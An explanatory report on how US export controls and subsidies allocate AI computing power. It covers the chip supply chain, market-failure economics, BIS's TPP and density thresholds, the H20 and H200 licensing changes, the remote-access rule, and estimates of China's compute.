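# Export Controls and Subsidies as Governance of AI Computing Power, and How to Steer Them with Less Market Distortion

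## What is AI computing power, and when does government intervention distort its market?

AI computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments influence who gets it in several ways. An export control forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to certain countries or users without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. A subsidy lowers a firm's or user's costs through a grant, a tax credit, a low-interest loan or free computing time. Some governments also buy shares in companies, or pay for computing capacity themselves and allocate it by rules other than price.

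All these measures move chips, money or computing time away from where private buyers and sellers would have sent them, and opponents often object that this distorts the market. Economists call a change in prices, quantities or competition a distortion if it moves resources away from their most valuable use, counting costs and benefits to people outside the transaction. By this definition, an intervention can also correct a market. Judging which it does requires knowing how the market works without government intervention: who supplies what, who can set prices, and which effects on others buyers and sellers ignore.

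### From the chipmaking machine to the cloud customer

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel finishes them much faster than an ordinary processor. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Yet the 2022 chip, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the 2016 one. Part of the long-run gain came from less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

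The supply chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The next stage is design. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer and occupies tens of thousands of employees at firms such as Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia dominates this stage, though its share depends on the date and the measure. Epoch AI credits it with about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use; Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. The difference between the two computing power figures may reflect rounding or method as much as a real decline, but competition is growing.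 In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You found that the total computing power of shipped TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Most chip designers own no factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that TSMC packages with the processor. Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of the 2025 total, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

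Finished chips go into data centres, most of which belong to a few hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also estimates that Google held the most, largely in chips of its own design. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

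The last link is the customer. Few AI developers are large enough to own all the computers they use, so most rent time from a cloud provider. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group data showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft had 20 percent (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*), which leaves about 47 percent for the other two, with Amazon the larger. These figures cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. In the year to the third quarter, Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) notes that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten.

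Supply along this chain is growing quickly but is slow to respond to demand. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But no single firm can raise output much by itself, because every stage has to expand in step. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the situation "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Such a shortage changes the effects of subsidies and bans.

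### Why governments reach for compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Regulators have focused mostly on compute because it is the easiest of these inputs to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the fact that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Several of the paper's nineteen contributors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. A shorter summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), acknowledges this and calls readers' suspicion "healthy". However, the four properties are claims about hardware that outsiders can check.

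Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and its operator needs land, cooling, a grid connection and permits before switching it on. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and had reached the equivalent of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. However, satellite images show the building but not the work inside it. Most large data centres also do things other than AI, and a determined government could put one underground.

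Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it by refusing to sell or rent it, or by disconnecting it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Unlike research talent, compute can also be measured in a common unit, even across chips of different designs. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". Both measure theoretical performance, and actual performance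 can differ. Counting chips is harder than rating them because manufacturers do not consistently disclose sales, and most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two.

Because supply is concentrated, a regulator has few companies to monitor, but this concentration is the property of computing power most likely to weaken. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors at over 90 percent. That category excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the figure is not comparable with today's three-fifths. ASML and TSMC have more secure positions. Lithography machines like ASML's took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival cannot appear within a budget cycle.

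These properties support three kinds of governance. *Visibility* means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Allocation* means changing who has compute to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. *Enforcement* means responding to rule violations, such as by cutting off an offender's access to compute. Heim and colleagues also proposed enforcing rules through chips whose networking limits how many can work together, but such chips did not exist at the time.

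Export controls, direct investment and subsidies are all ways of allocating compute, although different ministries run them. An export control takes chips away from some users. A factory grant or an equity stake tries to change where chips come from and who gets first call on them, and free computing time gives capacity to people who could not afford the market price. Heim and colleagues include both directions when they describe governments that "subsidise or limit access to compute". Allocation can overlap with enforcement, since a government that withholds chips from a rule-breaker is doing both. Grouping these policies together is still useful because we can then judge a ban and a grant by whether compute ends up in better hands than before.

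### What the market gets wrong by itself

Economists have names for the ways in which voluntary trade can produce a poor result, and each has a counterpart in the compute market.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. Suppose a cloud company rents chips to a customer who trains a model that later helps a third person design a pathogen. The rent covers electricity, hardware and staff, but not the harm to people who might fall ill, so the two parties will agree to more of this business than is good for society as a whole. Externalities can also be benefits: a firm that finds a cheaper way to train models earns only part of the gain if its rivals learn the method. Higher prices alone are not an externality in this sense. In 2025, demand for AI chips drove up the cost of memory for makers of phones, cars and game consoles, but the extra money they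 paid went to the memory makers, and high prices are how a market rations scarce goods.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be prevented from using. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as having the key attributes of a private good instead, because a chip busy with one job cannot do another and its owner can refuse access. The argument for public money therefore has to rest on what people produce with the chips. When an independent laboratory tests a company's safety claims and publishes the result, everybody can use the finding, including those who contributed nothing, so few will pay for it. The compute available to academics has grown much more slowly than industry's, and Sastry and colleagues worry that less of this testing gets done as a result. Free computing time produces a public good only if the recipient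 uses it to make one.

Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price well above the cost of supplying one more unit without losing its customers. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended in October 2026. That was 110 percent more than a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $51 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips from the four designers it tracks cost roughly $53 billion in the whole of 2025, only slightly more than NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in that one quarter.

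The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, while the component figure omits research, software and design. A wide margin during a shortage also does not prove market power, since even a competitive industry would charge as much as buyers were willing to pay. Google's growing output of TPUs suggests that large customers can partly reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Market power is a more serious worry for smaller customers, which cannot design their own chips. *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*, published in American Affairs in 2024, described nationalisation as one answer to AI's monopoly problem, and possibly a likely one.

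Deadweight loss is the value that disappears when a trade worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply does not take place. An example with invented numbers shows how to measure it. Say that an hour on an AI chip costs $2 to supply, and that customers rent 100 million hours at that price. The government then adds a charge of $1, the price goes to $3, and rentals fall to 80 million hours. The treasury collects $80 million, which is a transfer from customers and not a loss to the country. The loss lies in the 20 million hours that customers give up. If demand falls evenly as the price rises, those hours were worth on average $2.50 each to the people who would have used them, or 50 cents more than they cost:

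½ × $1 × 20 million = $10 million.

A dominant seller who raised the price by the same $1 would cause the same loss and keep the $80 million. A subsidy instead causes a loss by paying for hours that cost $2 to supply but that users value at less than $2.

Now suppose each hour of use also does $1 of harm to outsiders. The same charge prevents $20 million of harm and costs $10 million in forgone use, so the country gains $10 million. In this case the market is distorted without the charge, because the price leaves out a third of the true cost. "No distortion" therefore cannot simply mean "no intervention". Market failures can also offset each other. If a dominant seller already adds $1 to the price, that markup cuts use to the right level, and a government that breaks the seller's power without charging for the harm makes matters worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best: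 when a market has several failures, fixing one does not guarantee an improvement.

These market failures do not justify every government intervention. The compute market has each of them to some degree, so an official can always find one to cite. Governments also fail in their own ways, and Heim and colleagues warn that control over large amounts of compute invites corruption and regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own benefit.

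### Four tests for any instrument

It matters which market failure a policy addresses, because different failures call for opposite remedies. Dangerous use is a reason to want less of some kinds of computing, while market power is a reason to want more computing at a lower price, so a policy that claims to fix both deserves scrutiny. Some common aims, such as bringing jobs to a region or helping a national champion, do not address a market failure, though voters may still want them. The dependence of nearly every AI chip on factories in Taiwan is a more plausible case of market failure, because each buyer may insure against its own losses from an interruption but has little reason to insure against everyone else's.

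*How closely does it target that failure?* In the example above, suppose only 2 million of the 100 million hours cause harm, at $20 per hour. The general charge of $1 still costs $10 million in lost use. If it discourages harmful and harmless customers equally, it now prevents only $8 million of harm, so the country is worse off. Refusing service to the harmful customers would prevent all $40 million of harm and leave the other 98 million hours unaffected, but the supplier would have to recognise those customers, which is hard. Rules based on the amount of compute can also be badly targeted. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4, so a limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of AlphaFold 2's size would also catch many harmless ones. For subsidies, targeting depends on additionality, the part of an investment that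 would not have happened without the money, because a grant for a factory that the company was going to build anyway does not correct the failure.

The recipient of a subsidy may not be the one who ends up better off. Economists call the final division of gains and losses, after prices have adjusted, incidence, and it depends on how readily buyers and sellers can respond to price changes. Suppose a government gives universities $100 million to rent AI chips in a year when the number of chips is nearly fixed. The universities get more computing time by outbidding other buyers, which raises prices and passes part of the money to cloud companies, Nvidia and the memory makers. The effect should fade as factories expand. A shortage also softens the effect of an export ban on chip designers, because a designer that loses a foreign customer can sell the same chip to another waiting buyer. The foreign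 customer is still worse off, and whether that loss counts depends on whose welfare the government means to include.

*How can it be corrected or ended?* Rules about chips become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, and a performance limit that at first covers only the best chips soon covers ordinary ones too. Heim and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews for this reason, along with public consultation, reports on what the regulator has done, and a right to challenge it in court. Some instruments are much easier to reverse than others. A government can change the rate of a charge in the next budget. It can repeal an export control in a day, but foreign buyers who have meanwhile paid for a domestic substitute may not come back. Once a grant has been spent on building a factory, the government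 can only negotiate what the company still owes in return.

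## How do US export controls decide who gets AI chips?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls on AI chips and decides who gets a licence. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also exempts it from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect. Public consultation, which Heim and colleagues recommend for compute rules, therefore comes afterwards or not at all. BIS can close a gap in the rules soon after finding it, but a company that spends a year or longer designing a chip cannot know which limits will apply when the chip goes on sale.

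### One sale, from order to resale

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips from an American distributor. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

The distributor first classifies the chip. BIS's Commerce Control List gives every type of controlled item a code, and AI chips come under 3A090. As printed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), paragraph a of the entry covers the most powerful chips, paragraph b a band of weaker ones and paragraph c high-bandwidth memory. The entry applies to specialised processors such as TPUs as well as to graphics chips. It excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and a gaming card above that limit may qualify for a licence exception. The H200 falls under paragraph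 a. It would still be controlled if installed in a server, because matching entries cover computers that contain such chips.

BIS then checks the chip's destination. It sorts countries into groups, and China is in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Any chip in 3A090 needs a licence to go there. A German company's order for the same chip would normally not need a licence. It would need one if the company had a Chinese parent, because BIS considers where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered as well as the delivery address.

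The distributor then checks the buyer against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who sends a listed party an item under US jurisdiction generally needs a licence, even if other buyers in the same country could receive the item without one. BIS's usual policy is to refuse these licences. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Separate rules restrict sales to military and intelligence users that are not on the list.

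If the Shanghai company passes these checks, the distributor can apply. For an H200, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires nine sets of certifications and supporting details. Some protect American customers. The distributor must show that the sale won't delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users, which is hard to promise during a shortage. H200 shipments to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. Other certifications concern the buyer, which may not give military users access to the chips, even remotely, and must explain how it screens its customers and secures the building. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes 29.7 minutes per application, but that estimate is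 for its general form and is unlikely to include all these requirements.

BIS and other departments then assess the application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption. Since January 2026, BIS has applied case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter supplies the certifications. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so the order qualifies. The same chips would not qualify if they were already in a warehouse in Singapore, because the easier policy covers only exports from the United States.

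A licence applies to the stated buyer and use. The Shanghai company may need a new licence to resell the chips to another Chinese firm (an in-country transfer) or send them to a third country (a re-export). The reseller is liable for a violation, and so is the distributor if it knew of the plan or deliberately ignored the signs. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. Civil fines, which do not require proof of intent, can reach twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be $60 million for this order. But US authorities can reach a distributor in California much more easily than a reseller in Shanghai, and smugglers exploit this.

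### Why US law reaches factories in Taiwan

Many of the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan go to foreign customers without entering the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under US law. A chip made abroad is subject to US controls if it reaches the performance thresholds and was made either directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets the manufacturing condition because almost every advanced factory uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

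BIS used an earlier version of this rule against Huawei. The Entity List restricted what companies could send Huawei from the United States, but it did not stop TSMC from manufacturing chips that Huawei designed. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips, which cut Huawei off from TSMC.

In 2024 processors made by TSMC nevertheless turned up inside Huawei's Ascend chips, apparently because another company had ordered them. A factory receives a design and a customer's name, but the customer can misstate the chip's performance and its final user. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a 3A090 chip for data centres. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised certifies the chip's performance, or if the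 finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, has about 54 billion).

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Few chip rules loosen automatically like this as ordinary technology improves. The main TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022. Nvidia's best chip then was at 3.3 times the limit, and the later Blackwell B200 is at about 7.5 times.

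### How BIS measures a chip, and how Nvidia stayed below the limits

BIS calculates total processing performance with this formula, adding up the results for all the processing units on a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical maximum. The formula contains a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length compensates for the fact that chips handle shorter numbers faster. The A100, for example, performs 312 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers and 156 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and the result is the same:

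2 × 312 × 8 = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

When a chip's formats give different results, BIS uses the highest one. It ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for tables in which many entries are zero.

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on an equivalent measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly. BIS included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Nvidia could legally sell both to China, and a buyer with enough of them could still train large models, though somewhat less efficiently.

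BIS (2023) revised the limits a year later, describing the purpose as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military. The revision, published in the Federal Register (2023), replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs that don't consider link speed. A chip now falls under paragraph a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs.

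The density test stops a designer from evading the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. If it were cut into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958 and fall below a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, but its density would still be 19.4, so paragraph a would still apply. Cutting it into ten would avoid paragraph a, since each piece would have a TPP of only 1,583. BIS presumably accepted that gap because connecting so many small chips wastes time and power.

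Paragraph b covers weaker chips. It applies to those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid both ranges. It performs 148 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

Its TPP is 1.3 percent below the first limit, and its density is below 3.2. The table compares Nvidia's chips under the two sets of limits, using the fastest version of each chip.

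| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Limits of October 2022 | Limits of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

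Economists call this bunching. It also happens when people keep their income just below a tax threshold, and it is usually wasteful. An H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. The waste may be smaller than that comparison suggests, because Nvidia could make H20s from processors with too many defects to sell as H100s. Still, the limits gave Nvidia a reason to put engineering effort into making a chip worse.

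The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, an advantage that TPP does not measure. Its memory could deliver about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits output more than arithmetic speed does. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

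### Chipmaking machines and memory

The October 2022 rule also restricted US equipment for Chinese plants that make advanced processors and memory, because restricting finished chips would achieve less if China could easily make its own. BIS (2022) also required a licence when "U.S. persons" support such production. An American engineer who services a machine in one of these plants without a licence can therefore break the law even if the machine and its spare parts come from another country. To reduce the immediate disruption, BIS temporarily allowed some manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere. It revised the equipment controls in October 2023 and added more types of machines in December 2024. However, the Dutch and Japanese governments control exports of many of the most important machines, and the proposed MATCH Act would press them to adopt the American limits.

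The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese designers needed for their own AI chips and could buy from Korean manufacturers. Exporting this memory to China requires a licence if its speed divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical stack of the generation used in the H100 delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. However, the limit does not apply to memory packaged with a processor if processing is the main function of the combined chip. Until April 2025 a Chinese company could therefore buy 96 gigabytes of this memory without a licence if it was attached to an H20, but not if it was sold separately. The exemption makes sense for a control on components, but it means that only the processor limits restrict the complete chip.

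### From the H20 to the H200

The US then loosened its policy on sales to China. In summer 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, with the United States taking 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a BIS statement that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

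Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. These figures compare single chips. The gap in total computing power also depends on the number of chips that BIS licenses and the number that Chinese companies buy.

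The January rule discourages bunching better than its predecessors did. Its limits are just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, so they fit existing products closely. But the easier review covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The rule also caps shipments of each model at half of its American sales, so a chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero. However, the cap depends on American demand rather than an estimate of how much computing in China would be dangerous. If American customers bought twice as many H200s, the permitted quantity for China would double too.

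### Data centres abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole in the restrictions on physical sales. BIS closed much of the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

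Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a summary by a law firm, explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the threshold is:

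12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

That is a quarter of one percent of the 300,000 H100 equivalents in the largest data centre of mid-2025. It would restrict a serious attempt to train a frontier model, but also many ordinary businesses. It would treat a Chinese retailer that rents 800 H100s to translate product descriptions the same as a military contractor.

Data centres that share workloads and data as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. Separate sites with 757 H100s each would apparently remain below it, and Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers. The rule also applies if a data centre later changes its use, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Operators that already served Chinese companies above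 the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also took positions, which Morrison Foerster call "contestable", on whether earlier arrangements were legal, so some operators may face penalties for contracts they believed were lawful.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had published in January 2025 and declined to enforce from May. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and added licence requirements for five countries where BIS saw a risk that buyers would divert chips to China. The main requirements are now as follows.

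| Transaction | Current rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips up to the H200 class, exported from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the seller supplies the certifications |
| More powerful AI chips to China, or controlled AI chips to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, except for qualifying buyers with US headquarters |
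| Controlled AI chips for a data centre in any country that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Licence |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately to China | Licence |
| Controlled AI chips to most US allies | No licence, unless one of the rows above applies |

### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on AI models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The apparent reason was the models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and companies and governments in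 allied countries lost access without warning. The order targeted the risk badly, because a restriction on foreigners also cut off every American user. Lawfare reported in October that access returned on 1 July. The 2018 act covers technology as well as goods, and export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had created a control category for the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It deleted the category in November, but the powers in the act remain.

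### The export controls in the defence bill

Congress may soon put some of these limits into law. Members try to attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy, because Congress nearly always passes it. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, added his AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

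The export controls gained support after a Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about the diversion of chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that by 9 December the House's final text included the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which aims to make chips easier to trace. Congress was on course to pass the package within days, but the president would still have to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

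The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales, so the act would change little at first. But BIS can reverse its own policy, as it did for the H200, while only Congress could end the statutory ban early. Sales of the H200 could apparently continue, since its TPP is less than half that of a Blackwell B200.

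## Have the chip controls worked, and what have they cost?

Supporters of the chip controls want them to slow the development of China's military, frontier AI models and chip industry. These aims can conflict. If a Chinese AI developer can't buy Nvidia chips and turns to Huawei, its next model may come out later, but Huawei gains a customer it might not have won in open competition. Whether the controls have worked also depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. If Chinese models are close behind American ones, the controls may have failed, or they may have kept Chinese developers from catching up.

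### How much computing power China can get

The controls restrict China's supply of chips, so their effect should be easiest to see there. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider because Ascend chips are weaker. Huawei's chips would provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

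Nvidia was already ahead of Huawei when the controls began, but the controls explain much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory, and about a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied. The stockpile should run out this year, about two years after the December 2024 restriction on memory, and only then will the restriction have its full effect. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

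Comparisons of arithmetic speed make Huawei's chips look worse than they are for some uses. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At these prices, Nvidia's chip performs 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are equal in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for generating text. In practice, Nvidia's more mature software probably restores some of its lead.

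Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use, leaving out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. Using estimates of Huawei's sales over time, they inferred that the other buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

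Horinger seems to be a fair example of a large Chinese site, since Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. It is also growing slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But the size of China's largest site doesn't show how much computing power the country has in total, because China can spread its chips over more buildings.

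Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites South China Morning Post figures that China gets the equivalent of 1 million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026 and will get 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for that year. The two are not strictly comparable, since one is rented capacity and the other is a year's production, but the export ban evidently left open a very large and mostly legal alternative. The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, so the real number may be much lower.

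Estimates of China's total supply remain rough for this reason. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power unless it requires something like identity checks on customers who buy or rent it.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the figures on chips suggest. In late November 2026 the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. This estimate is rough, and the longer lead cannot result from the November rule, which had been in force for only ten days. The gap had been narrowing earlier. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from nine percent to two in thirteen months.

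Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers had access to American technology. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 export limits. Parekh lists three other sources: smuggled chips, chips rented outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. Chip controls do not prevent this kind of training, known as distillation, which transfers some of the benefit of American computing power without moving any chips.

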